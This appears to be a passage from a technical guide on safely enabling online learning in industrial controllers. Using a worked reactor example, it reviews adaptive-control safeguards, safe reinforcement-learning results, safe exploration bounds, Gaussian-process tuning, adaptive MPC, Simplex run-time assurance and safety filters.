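With a **dead zone**, the controller stops updating while the error is no larger than disturbances alone could cause. At the starting gain of 1.2, a disturbance of 1 causes a deviation of 2 degrees, so the gain stays at 1.2 if the controller ignores deviations up to 2. However, the controller never corrects an error inside the zone, and someone must know the size of the disturbance. If an engineer guessed half the true value and set the zone at 1 degree, the gain would climb towards 2.2, past the limit.

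**Parameter projection** keeps each parameter within a preset range by stopping updates at the limits. The engineer has to know in advance a range in which every value is safe and that includes a good value for every plant condition. Under a steady disturbance, the gain may drift to a limit and stay there. A narrow range also leaves little room for adaptation. Within the robust design's range of 1.24 to 1.33, adaptation is harmless if the valve responds promptly, but a fixed gain of 1.25 performs nearly as well.

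Projection has the best theoretical support against neglected dynamics. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth version to obtain a robustness result that holds for any starting state of the plant. The result covers only linear plants whose state variables are all measured, which excludes many industrial processes. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes how obtaining practically useful stability margins remained an open problem long after the theory's foundations were laid in the early 1980s.

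**Leakage** adds a term to each update that pulls the parameter back towards a starting value. In the reactor, the update becomes 0.001·(x² − 5·(K − 1.2)), and the gain settles at about 1.6 under the constant disturbance. This works like the penalty on large weights in machine learning. Because the pull never stops, the controller slowly loses what it has learned whenever the plant is quiet, and if the plant requires a gain far from the starting value, the gain never quite reaches it.

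**Normalisation** divides the update by 1 + x², which prevents a large deviation from causing a huge jump in the gain. At a deviation of 20 degrees, the plain rule changes the gain by 0.4 in one step, and the normalised rule changes it by less than 0.001. As a result, the controller adapts slowly when the error is largest. Normalisation doesn't stop drift, because the update is still positive at every step.

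With **slow adaptation**, the parameters change much more slowly than the plant responds, so an engineer can analyse the loop almost as if the parameters were fixed. But the controller can't follow a sudden change. When the reactor's valve lost 40% of its strength, the tank went outside its 3-degree limit on the third step, long before slow adaptation could have had any effect. Slow adaptation also only delays drift. At a tenth of the adaptation speed, the reactor's gain still reaches 2, but after about 4,000 steps instead of 400.

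A **minimum dwell time**, which makes the controller hold each set of parameters for a minimum period, prevents the growth seen with the two settings. The engineer has to calculate the period for every pair of settings the controller might use, and the rule doesn't limit the values the parameters eventually reach. The controller must also keep a bad setting until the period is over. If the reactor's gain is wrongly set to zero for five steps, a deviation grows by 61% even without disturbance. This delay matters for designs meant to react quickly, such as the multiple-model method of Narendra and Balakrishnan, which compares several models of the plant and switches to the one with the smallest error.

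No single repair covers every failure, so a practical design needs several. A reasonable combination for a loop like this one is projection into a range the engineer has checked, a dead zone based on measured disturbances, and a check on excitation before each update. With such precautions, adaptive control has been used in industry. Annaswamy and Fradkov list commercial products, including ASEA's Novatune in the 1980s and a later adaptive predictive controller called BrainWave, as well as applications in chemical reactors, cement mills and paper machines. They also say that industry has adopted adaptive control more slowly than MPC.

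### Adaptive neural networks

The cancellation in the stability proof works because the unknown gain multiplies a measured signal, so the error depends linearly on that gain. In a neural network, only the last layer's weights enter linearly. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that many adaptive designs with deep networks therefore adjust only that layer and freeze the rest, which allows the same kind of Lyapunov function. Very few results cover designs that also adjust the hidden layers.

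They also describe a realistic case in which a network controls the plant well after extensive training, but then the plant changes unexpectedly, as do the disturbances or neglected dynamics. They expect this loop to be highly prone to bursting, now across thousands of weights instead of two gains, and they call its analysis an open problem. The usual repairs are also harder to apply. An engineer can check a range for one gain with simple arithmetic, but projecting a network's weights into a safe range requires knowing which combinations of weights are safe.

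## Set the conditions for learning in service

Deciding whether to allow learning in service mostly means deciding how much may change between one proof and the next. The table lists four policies, from most to least restrictive.

| Policy | Guarantee | What it assumes | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, retrained on a schedule | the proof for the current version | the plant stays in the environment range until the next retraining | the plant leaves the range between dates |
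| Choice among controllers verified beforehand | each controller's own proof, plus a dwell time where needed | one of them suits the present plant and the selector finds it | a wrong choice, or a plant that none of them covers |
| A few parameters adjusted within a proved set | one proof for every value in the set | the proof's plant range still includes the real plant | a parameter drifts to the edge of the set and stays there |
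| Unrestricted online learning | none, or a limit on averages | varies with the algorithm | a violation during learning, or the loss of an earlier skill |

A retraining schedule can handle wear that is slow and roughly known. If the reactor's valve loses 1% of its original strength each month, the rule u = −1.2x keeps the tank within 3 degrees for about 27 months, so yearly retraining leaves plenty of margin. The schedule does not help if the valve loses a third of its strength overnight. Schoellig and colleagues focus on this kind of offline learning, in which data collection and training happen separately from operation.

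Two gains would give the reactor a small library of verified controllers. With K at 1.25, the 3-degree limit holds for b from 0.347 to 1.413, and with K at 0.9 it holds from 0.481 to 1.963. Either gain works in the overlap, from 0.481 to 1.413, so the selector only has to distinguish a badly worn valve from an unusually strong one. A mistake outside the overlap is serious. At b = 1.8 the higher gain makes the loop unstable, and at b = 0.4 the lower gain lets a constant disturbance of 1 hold the tank 3.8 degrees too hot. A wide overlap is worth some loss of performance because it makes the selector unlikely to choose a gain that fails.

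Adjusting the gain continuously within a proved set removes the need for a selector, but the robust design's range of 1.24 to 1.33 is too narrow for adjustment to help much. A wider set requires better knowledge of b, which has to come from data.

Unrestricted learning sometimes comes with a guarantee too, though usually a weaker one. In *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) start from an existing control law and let a program search a whole space of alternatives. The program randomly draws a possible cost function from its current estimates and applies the best law for that draw, so it occasionally tries uncertain options. It changes the law only at the start of a new data segment, partly because frequent updates could make the loop oscillate. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the state stays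 bounded. Even if that average were only 1 for the reactor's temperature deviation, the tank could still be 3 degrees or more from its setpoint up to a ninth of the time.

### Keeping constraints and earlier skills

Continual RL is online learning for conditions that keep changing and may return. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether such programs can respect a constraint and also keep their earlier skills. They used three simulated robots:

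- The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, must go fast but stay below 3.2 metres per second. It loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, with a change every million time steps.
- The ant, which has four legs, has a similar speed limit and loses two legs at a time.
- A robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, and must not tip over a mug of coffee. The task changes every two million steps.

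The researchers assumed the program knew when each change happened. The constraints were soft, so a violation added to a cost but did not end the run.

A common remedy for forgetting is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After each task, the program estimates the importance F of every network weight θ. In later training it adds a penalty

sum of (λ/2)·F·(θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the weight's old value and λ sets the strength. Safe EWC, one of two methods that Coursey and colleagues propose, also subtracts five times the constraint cost from the reward. The table compares it with a standard RL algorithm (PPO), PPO with EWC alone, and an algorithm that limits the expected cost (CPO). Forgetting is the performance lost on returning to a task, as a fraction of what training had gained.

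| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |

On the cheetah, CPO cut the cost by more than 90% compared with PPO but forgot more than twice as much. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the least forgetting, but earned about a fifth less reward than PPO. On the arm, Safe EWC mostly failed to learn the tasks, so its low forgetting there means little. Costs on the arm also varied enormously across the five runs, so the ranking of the methods by cost is uncertain there.

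The conflict does not appear in every case. Another constrained method, which adjusts its penalty with a PID rule, forgot no more than PPO on the cheetah and had a cost of 577, but it completed only 1% of the arm's tasks.

The most dangerous time was when the task changed. CPO's violations jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned.

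Coursey and colleagues also tried putting the cost penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. They suggest that violations rose sharply because the penalty was too weak. However, the reported reward, forgetting and cost match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the penalty probably had no effect. This would happen if the recorded cost entered the loss as a constant.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often a plant would violate its limits. At one step per second, a million steps of trial and error take 11.6 days, and no reactor could tolerate violations throughout that time. Changes in a plant usually come without warning, and many are gradual. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to need less adaptation but to be harder to detect. The finding most likely to apply to plants is that a network can lose a constraint it learned through rewards when something else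 changes. A temperature limit therefore belongs in a fixed part of the controller, where training can't alter it. For a plant that returns to earlier conditions, such as a winter feedstock, a library of verified controllers also avoids forgetting because it keeps the old versions.

### Evidence before commitment

Better algorithms may forget less, but *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) describes a limit that applies to every algorithm. A controller that must be safe under every plausible model may be unable to gather the evidence that would allow it to perform better.

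The main example is a device that runs for T rounds. In each round the controller chooses a command u from 0 to 1 and earns a reward of u. The command uses up thermal headroom d, the heating that the device can still take before it breaks its limit:

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

The headroom must never fall below zero. The wear coefficient θ is 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one. The controller doesn't know which it has, and sees only θ·u(t) plus random noise. Suppose the headroom is 4, the noise variance is 1 and T is 1,000. The argument then goes as follows:

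1. While the device may be worn, the squares of all commands together must not exceed 4. The best safe plan is about 0.063 in every round, which earns 63 in total. A controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000.
2. Each reading gives u²/2 nats of evidence on average. A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and each nat multiplies the odds in favour of the true explanation by about 2.7 in a typical run.
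3. The squares add up to at most 4, so the controller can collect at most 2 nats, which is odds of about 7 to 1. Waiting longer does not help, because the limit does not depend on T.
4. Sooner or later the controller must either stay cautious or commit. Commitment is the first command after which no safe continuation exists if the device is worn. The reading produced by that command comes too late to justify it.
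5. The specification allows a violation with probability at most 1/T², here one in a million, whichever device it is. The controller may therefore commit on a worn device in at most one run in a million. To commit regularly on a healthy one, it needs evidence of the order of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

For I nats of evidence, Saligrama's explicit lower bound on the lost reward is, apart from a negligible term,

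(1,000 − 63)·(½·e^(−I) − 1/T²)

The lower bound on loss stays positive until I reaches 2·log T − log 2, about 13.1 nats. Beyond that the bound is uninformative, but this doesn't prove that the controller can adapt. At 2 nats the bound gives a loss of only about 63. The exact form of the theorem gives a much stronger result: with 2 nats, the controller can commit in at most about 18% of runs on a healthy device, so it loses on average at least 769 of the possible 1,000.

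The limit depends on the plant and its sensors, which an engineer can sometimes change. If the headroom recovers by 0.1 per round, as when a motor cools between loads, the available evidence grows with time and reaches 13.8 nats after about 240 rounds. A sensor that measures headroom directly helps even more. Once the commands have used 2 units of headroom on a worn device, its level differs from a healthy device's by 2 units. Each later reading then adds 2 nats without further risk, so seven readings are enough. An engineer who can't safely test a component should probably try to improve the sensor before working on the algorithm.

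A controller can also achieve part of the improvement with limited evidence. In one simulation, a disturbance affected one of eight possible locations, and the controller had 36 rounds of safe testing to find it. When the controller considered only the locations that the tests had not ruled out, its average reward per round rose from 0.157 to 0.389, compared with 1 for a controller that knew the location.

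The theorem applies to specifications that limit the probability of any violation. It may not apply to those that limit the total number of violations, because they allow risky tests that the first kind forbids.

### When safe experiments can be repeated

Saligrama also gives a positive result for a vehicle that must stop before a wall at distance D and whose braking efficiency θ is fixed but unknown. The controller chooses an entry speed of √(2Dθ), using the lower end of its confidence interval for θ. It then brakes fully, measures the deceleration and starts again from the same place. Every stop is safe with high probability and adds the same amount of information, so the interval shrinks and the speed approaches the best safe speed. The total loss over T stops grows no faster than √(T·log T), so the average loss per stop goes to zero.

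If the controller used its best estimate of θ instead of the lower end, the vehicle would hit the wall half the time, because the estimate is too high in half of all cases and any overestimate at this boundary is a violation. More data reduces the size of the overshoot but not how often it happens. With a noise level of 0.3, after 100 stops the controller must subtract about 0.07 from its estimate to keep the chance of a violation at the next stop to 1%. The same mistake is easy to make in a plant, for example by setting the feed rate to the highest value that the estimated cooling capacity allows.

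A batch reactor resembles the braking example fairly well, since each batch starts from about the same state. A continuous unit may never return to a common starting point, and fouling violates the assumption that θ is fixed. The theorem also covers only one unknown number, and the engineer must know whether a higher or lower estimate of it is more cautious.

### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

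Gaussian-process methods tune a controller through similar experiments. SafeOpt, an early and widely extended method, uses a Gaussian process to predict the performance and the constraints for every candidate setting. It starts from settings known to be safe, then tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be best or might enlarge the safe set. *GoSafe* (2021) explains that SafeOpt can find the best setting connected to the starting set, to a chosen precision, while staying safe with high probability. However, SafeOpt can miss a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

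SafeOpt assumes that a setting found safe remains safe, which a changing plant can contradict. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, therefore let the safe set shrink as well as grow. Their algorithm accepts a new setting only if, for each constraint, some setting in the previous safe set satisfies

l − Lx·(distance between the two settings) − L ≥ 0

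Here l is the lowest plausible constraint margin at the old setting, Lx is the fastest the margin can change from one setting to another, and L is the most it can change in one time step.

Suppose the program is tuning a gain, the lower bound l on the temperature margin is 0.8 degrees, Lx is 4 degrees per unit of gain, and L is 0.1 degrees. Gains within 0.175 of the present one then count as safe. Without new evidence, l falls by 0.1 degrees at every step, and after eight steps even the present gain no longer counts as safe.

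The accompanying theorem guarantees, with a probability the engineer chooses, that every setting in the safe set meets the constraints at all times. It requires a safe starting set, valid values of Lx and L, and a bound on the complexity of the unknown functions that is hard to measure on a real plant. The algorithm needs no separate change detector. Li and colleagues note that an earlier design restarts exploration from a backup policy when it detects a change, and that this restart may not trigger reliably.

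If the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm terminates. A tank with a runaway reaction still needs a controller at that moment, so the engineer has to provide one.

*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) reports hardware experiments with sudden changes in damping and in the feed-forward gain, which scales the part of the command that does not depend on an error. The program found new optimal settings without violating the constraints. In a test with gradual drift, it treated samples as less certain as they aged. This slowed learning, and the program met its stopping criterion in only 74 of 300 iterations on average.

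### Uncertainty sets that shrink around old data

Adaptive MPC can learn the plant's parameters while it plans. It keeps the set of parameter values consistent with the data and accepts a plan only if the limits hold for every value in that set. As the set shrinks, the plans can become less cautious.

Suppose the reactor's engineer initially knows only that b is between 0.35 and 1. The tank is 3 degrees too hot, the controller applies −3.6, and the next deviation is 1.7 degrees. With a disturbance of at most 1, b must then be between 0.167 and 0.722. Later the tank is 3 degrees too cold, the controller applies 3.6, and the next deviation is −0.6 degrees, which puts b between 0.472 and 1.028. Combining both readings with the initial range narrows b to between 0.472 and 0.722. A gain of 0.95 is now enough to hold the 3-degree limit, and it moves the valve less than the original gain of 1.2.

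For linear models with bounded disturbances, *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2019) proves that such a controller is input-to-state stable and recursively feasible, meaning that if it has a valid plan now, it will have one at every later step. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) gives a similar feasibility proof. New data never enlarge the set predicted for a future step, so a plan valid for the old set remains valid for the new one. The terminal set, however, must be invariant for every parameter value in the original range, so learning can make the plans less conservative, but the fallback at the end of each plan does not depend on it.

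A problem arises if the plant changes after the set has shrunk. If the valve loses 28% of its strength, b falls to 0.36, which is still inside the original range. Under a constant disturbance of 1, a gain of 1.25, chosen for the whole range without learning, would hold the tank at 2.9 degrees and meet the specification. The learned gain of 0.95 lets the tank rise to 4.1 degrees, which violates it.

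New readings can reveal the mistake. If one fits no value in the set, the set becomes empty, which shows that some assumption has failed. In this loop, the tank can't leave the 3-degree band without such a reading, because every value in the set would have kept it inside. But the set may not become empty until the tank leaves the band. For example, the tank can be at 2.87 degrees without contradicting the old set, and then one full disturbance takes it to 3.2 degrees and empties the set. If the controller returns at once to the original range and a gain of 1.25, the tank is back below 3 degrees within two steps.

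In *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017) handle gradual change by loosening each old measurement a little at every step. If b can change by at most 0.001 per step, the learned lower limit of 0.472 falls back to 0.35 after 122 steps. If the set becomes empty, they suggest treating this as a sign of an abrupt change and restarting from the full original range. Their method assumes a plant that is stable without control, so it doesn't cover the reactor as it stands.

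Using a moving window of recent data does not necessarily remove the effect of older measurements. In *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019), each update uses a window of recent measurements but also intersects the result with the previous set, so a limit can remain after the measurement that produced it has left the window.

Expired knowledge is hard to replace, because good control rarely produces informative readings. A single reading locates b only to within 1/|u|. When the tank is near its setpoint and the action is 1 unit, that is ±1, which is too wide a range to be useful. Without test moves to supply persistent excitation, the set of possible values for b slowly widens and the controller returns to its cautious gain. This is the right behaviour for a hard limit, though an operator may think the controller is getting worse for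 no reason.

### Conditions for enabling online updates

An engineer should be able to confirm each of these conditions before switching updates on. The numbers are for the reactor.

1. **A measured need.** A fixed controller, or a choice among verified ones, loses enough performance to justify the extra proof.
2. **A proved set.** One proof covers every parameter value that the updates can produce, over the whole environment range. For b from 0.35 to 1, this means gains from 1.24 to 1.33.
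3. **An expiry rule for data.** If the controller relies on a narrower range learned from data, that range widens with age, at a rate based on wear records. A sudden fault can exceed any such rate.
4. **A bound on step size.** The gain changes by at most 0.01 per update, with at least 50 steps between updates. Crossing the whole proved set then takes about 450 steps, which leaves time to notice a drift.
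5. **Informative data.** The program skips an update when the recent actions were too small to say anything about b, or when a sensor is in doubt.
6. **Limits outside the learner.** The temperature limit, the proved set, the step bound and the stopping rule are in fixed code that no update can change.
7. **A frozen reference version.** The last approved controller stays loaded and unchanged, and calculates its own action at every step for comparison. Somebody checks regularly that it still suits the plant, because a version approved for the old valve may be no refuge after a large change.
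8. **A rule for stopping.** Updates stop if the uncertainty set or the safe set becomes empty, if the gain stays at the edge of its range for ten updates, if the deviation exceeds 2.5 degrees for more than 5 steps, or if the learned action differs from the reference by more than 1 unit. The loop then returns to the reference version, since freezing the latest parameters could preserve the very values that caused the problem. Updates resume only after a person has found the cause.

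## Add a monitor and a backup controller

The stopping rule for online updates returns the loop to a frozen reference controller, which only helps if that controller can still recover the plant at the time of the switch. In the Simplex architecture, software checks this condition at every step. The architecture works for both fixed and changing learned controllers.

### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system consists of a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a backup controller with a proved region of recovery, and a decision module that switches between them.

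*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a better process, which the line manager refused to install because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the rest outvote the upgrade, and if they upgrade the majority, one bug stops the plant. Sha and colleagues therefore let the controllers differ and judged each by whether it kept the plant out of harmful states. In their demonstration, visitors could put any bug they liked into the software balancing a pendulum, and their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

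Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a combined system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other.

### The switching condition

Let R be a set of states that lies inside the plant's limits and is invariant under the backup controller. At each step the decision module predicts the next state and applies this rule:

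pass the proposed action u if the next state stays in R for every allowed disturbance; otherwise apply the backup's action

Suppose the plant is in R now. If the module passes u, the next state is in R because the module checked it. If the module switches to the backup, the next state is in R because R is invariant under the backup. The same argument applies at every later step, so the plant never leaves R, whatever the learned controller proposes. Because the proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

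Suppose the reactor's safety instrumented system shuts the plant down at a deviation of 10 degrees, and the backup is the usual rule u = −1.2x. In the healthy plant, full cooling can just hold the tank at 10 degrees against the worst disturbance, so the band |x| ≤ 10 is invariant and can serve as R. If the tank is 9 degrees too hot and the learned controller proposes u = 0, the next deviation could be 9.9 + 1 = 10.9 degrees, which is above the limit. The module therefore switches to the backup, which applies full cooling (u = −4) and keeps the next deviation to at most 8.9 degrees.

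For a complicated plant, R may be too hard to calculate in advance. The software can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state at every step and check that it brings the plant to a small set of states already known to be safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses runtime checks instead of verifying the backup in advance, so the backup can be an MPC or a neural network.

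Aviation has the most experience with this kind of design, which engineers there call run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in 2016. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The pilot was the unproved controller here. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) divides such a system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. It lets developers upgrade the unproved function after certification, and its examples include a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM developed it mainly for drones, so a process plant can borrow the structure but can't cite compliance as evidence that it is safe.

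### Safety filters and their costs

Simplex replaces the whole action even when a small change would do. A safety filter looks for the smallest sufficient change. For the hot side of the reactor, the next deviation must satisfy

1.1x + 0.5u + 1 ≤ 10, so u ≤ 18 − 2.2x

At 9 degrees the upper limit is −1.8, so the filter changes the proposed action from 0 to −1.8, and the tank reaches at most 10 degrees. Four families of methods extend this calculation to harder plants.

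**Reachability analysis** calculates the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the system within the limits. It starts with all states inside the limits and keeps only those from which some action leads back into the set under every disturbance. It repeats this step until the set stops changing. For the healthy reactor, the set stays at 10 degrees. With a valve that has lost 40% of its strength, the set shrinks from 10 to 9.27, then to 8.61, and eventually to 2. The usual methods do this offline on a grid. With each added state variable, the grid grows as fast as the number of boxes in a Lyapunov verifier. Working online avoids storing the grid, but the bounds on predicted states loosen as errors accumulate, and the calculation may miss its deadline.

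A **control barrier function** h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step the filter chooses u to

minimise (u − u_learned)² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x)

for every allowed disturbance, where α is between 0 and 1. On the hot side of the reactor h is 10 − x. With α at 1, the filter gives −1.8 as before. With α at 0.5, the tank may use up only half of its remaining margin in one step, so the filter gives −2.8. The online problem is small if the action enters the plant's equations linearly. Finding an h that respects the actuator limits is much harder, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe it as an open problem for nonlinear plants. If h is wrong, the filter may reach a state where no action satisfies its condition.

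A **predictive safety filter** works like an MPC whose objective is to leave the learned controller alone. It searches for a plan u(0), …, u(N−1) that

minimises (u(0) − u_learned)² subject to the limits at every step and a final state in the terminal set

It applies u(0) and keeps the rest of the plan in case the next search fails. Disturbances require longer plans. With |x| ≤ 2 as the terminal set and a constant disturbance of 1, five steps of full cooling are enough to recover from 5.0 degrees, ten from 6.9 and 22 from 9.0. The plan must also react to each disturbance as it arrives, because the effects of unknown disturbances would otherwise grow by 10% per step.

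**Shielding** removes unsafe actions from the learned controller's choices, often during RL training as well as in service. An offline program divides the states into cells and tabulates the safe actions for each. Suppose the reactor's valve has five settings, −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and each cell is one degree wide. Between 8 and 9 degrees, the shield allows only −4 and −2 because 0 is unsafe at the hot end of the cell. It also blocks 0 at 8.1 degrees, where 0 would be safe. Smaller cells block fewer safe actions but need a larger table.

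| Method | Offline work | Online work | Effect of more state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | prove the backup's region R | one prediction and a membership check | proving R gets harder; the check can stay cheap |
| Reachability | find all recoverable states | look up the next state | grid grows exponentially |
| Barrier function | find a valid h | a small optimisation | optimisation stays small; finding h gets harder |
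| Predictive filter | find a terminal set | optimise a whole plan | moderate growth for linear plants; solving time hard to bound for nonlinear ones |
| Shielding | list safe actions for each cell | look up the list | number of cells grows exponentially |

Jäger and colleagues report that certifying one backup controller offline took about 100 minutes on a laptop for a robot with two state variables.

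They also object that barrier filters cause chattering, meaning rapid changes in the action near the edge of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues instead expect chattering from Simplex and smooth actions from barrier filters. In the reactor, Hobbs and colleagues are right. If the learned controller proposes 0, the filter starts acting at 8.18 degrees, and its action changes by 2.2 units per degree. A measurement error of 0.1 degrees therefore changes the filter's action by 0.22 units, whereas the same error can make Simplex's action jump by 4 units. A plant may behave worse if its constraints conflict or its filter runs too slowly.

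### A filter with the wrong model

All these calculations assumed that b was 0.5. Suppose the valve has lost 40% of its strength undetected, so b is 0.3. The filter again approves −1.8 at 9 degrees, but the action now removes 0.54 degrees instead of 0.9. The tank can then reach 10.36 degrees, which shuts down the plant.

A larger correction at 9 degrees wouldn't solve the problem. With b at 0.3, an action of −3 keeps the next deviation within 10 degrees, but the deviation could then reach 10.8 even with full cooling. The recoverable set ends at 2 degrees, so the filter should have acted well before 9. Designing for the weaker valve from the start is safe but restrictive, because allowing for a 20% loss shrinks the recoverable set from 10 degrees to 6.

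AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, propose a compromise that they call look-back adaptive control barrier functions. The filter keeps a bank of candidate models and does the following at every step:

1. Predict the latest measurement with each model, and add up each model's squared errors over the last W steps.
2. Keep every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest.
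3. Choose the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for every model kept.

When η is 0, the filter uses only the best model. Raising η far enough makes it keep every model in the bank and become a worst-case filter. Old data leave the window after W steps, so the filter can react to an abrupt change without a separate detection step.

The safety theorem has two main conditions. The models kept must include one that does not overestimate the real plant's safety, and some action must satisfy all the constraints. Either condition could fail in the reactor. After an action of −1.8, models with b at 0.5 and 0.3 predict temperatures only 0.36 degrees apart, which a disturbance of up to 1 degree can easily hide, so the best-fitting model may be the wrong one. If the filter keeps both models, it correctly requires an action of −3 at 9 degrees, but there may be no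 safe action at the next step.

In simulation, a drone had to fly through five gates while the wind reversed without warning and an unknown payload raised its mass by 30%. The bank held 11,341 models and looked back over 0.1 seconds. Each method flew from the same 26 starting points:

| Filter | Safe runs | Safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true parameters | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
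| Robust adaptive | 88% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive | 69% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Fixed worst case | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed nominal model | 46% | 0% |

The worst-case filter was safe only because the drone immediately climbed out of the arena and never returned. The three competing adaptive methods were at a disadvantage because they modelled the disturbance as an extra force rather than a change in how strongly the thrust acts. All their collisions happened after the filter found no safe action and the software applied the unfiltered command. In that situation, a reactor should apply the backup controller's action or shut down. Even with success in all 26 runs, the failure rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence.

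Keeping more models increased the safety margin. On varied courses, the median closest distance to an obstacle rose from 16.7 cm at η = 0 to 21.0 cm at η = 0.01 and 26.7 cm at η = 0.05.

The hardware tests compared LBA-CBF with a filter that used a fixed model. A small drone with a bank of 250,000 models flew past an obstacle while a fan blew it sideways. It stayed clear in all eight runs with LBA-CBF but violated the limit in six of eight with the fixed filter. When hovering beside the obstacle, the drone crashed after about 8 seconds with the fixed filter and hovered more than twice as long with LBA-CBF. It also stayed safe with LBA-CBF while carrying a swinging payload, which the researchers then cut loose in flight. A miniature race car using LBA-CBF completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, but crashed on both with the fixed model.

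All the hardware tests set η to 0, so they are evidence only for fast adaptation to the best-fitting model. Keeping several plausible models has been tried only in simulation. The computing load looks manageable, since updating the 11,341 models took 0.95 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The filter would still fail if a valve fault resembled no model in the bank.

### Triggers based on unfamiliar inputs

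A monitor can also hand control to the backup when the learned controller's inputs look unlike its training data. The simplest measure is how many standard deviations a reading lies from the training average. For several readings, the Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how they normally vary together. A tank that is 2 degrees too hot and a fully open cooling valve may each be ordinary, but the combination might be rare. Another measure is disagreement among several networks, as in Google and Trane's chiller program.

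These triggers measure how familiar the readings are, which is only loosely related to danger. A new feedstock may produce unfamiliar readings and do no harm. A PID loop with a drifting thermometer still produces familiar readings, and a valve that has lost 40% of its strength may go unnoticed while the tank is near its setpoint.

A trigger that checks once a second and wrongly fires on one normal reading in a thousand produces about 86 false alarms a day. If a dangerous new condition occurs once a month and the trigger catches 90% of them, operators see roughly 2,600 false alarms a month and an average of 0.9 real ones. Requiring three unusual readings in a row removes most of the false alarms if successive errors are independent, but it delays the response, and three wrong commands can bring the reactor to the limit of what it can recover from.

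The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues report a pilot's warning that pilots would probably switch off the F-16 system after a single unnecessary pull-up. A lift door can reopen unnecessarily many times a day, but it must not miss a person. A plant can probably accept an occasional unnecessary switch to the backup controller, but not 86 a day. One sensible use of an unfamiliar-input trigger is to reduce the learned controller's authority early, while still relying on the switching condition for protection.

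### How the design fails

**Shared sensors.** If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, a tank at 9 degrees appears to be at 6. The filter then predicts a deviation of at most 7.6 and passes u = 0, but the tank can reach 10.9. The monitor needs its own measurement so that it doesn't share this error. Hobbs and colleagues mention checks for missing signals and unreasonable values, but a 3-degree drift would pass both. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it pull the aircraft down into the ground. The reactor's monitor should instead respond to a failed measurement by starting a safe shutdown, because the reactor runs away without control.

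A fault can weaken both the learned controller and its backup if they use the same cooling valve. Suppose the valve has lost 40% of its strength and there is a constant disturbance of 1. If the backup takes over at 5 degrees, it applies full cooling, but the tank still warms to 5.3 degrees. With this fault, the backup has no invariant band at full feed. If the decision module also halves the feed, and this halves the largest disturbance, the same backup rule recovers the tank from anywhere below 7 degrees. A good backup therefore acts through at least one component that the learned controller doesn't depend on.

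**Repeated switching.** If the learned controller regains control as soon as its action passes the check, it may cause another handover one step later. A latched system keeps the backup in control until the plant meets a separate release condition, which must be reachable. Under a constant disturbance of 1, the reactor's backup never quite brings the tank down to 2 degrees, so a release threshold of 2 could keep the plant on the backup indefinitely. With a threshold of 2.5, recovery from 9 degrees takes 22 steps.

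If the monitor checks only the temperature and can switch before the next step, it must switch to the backup controller above 6.36 degrees, because one command of +4 could take the tank from there to 10. If switching takes one step longer, the threshold drops to 3.06 degrees. Tabatabaeipour and Blanke use the region of attraction to find the time available for recovery in *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*.

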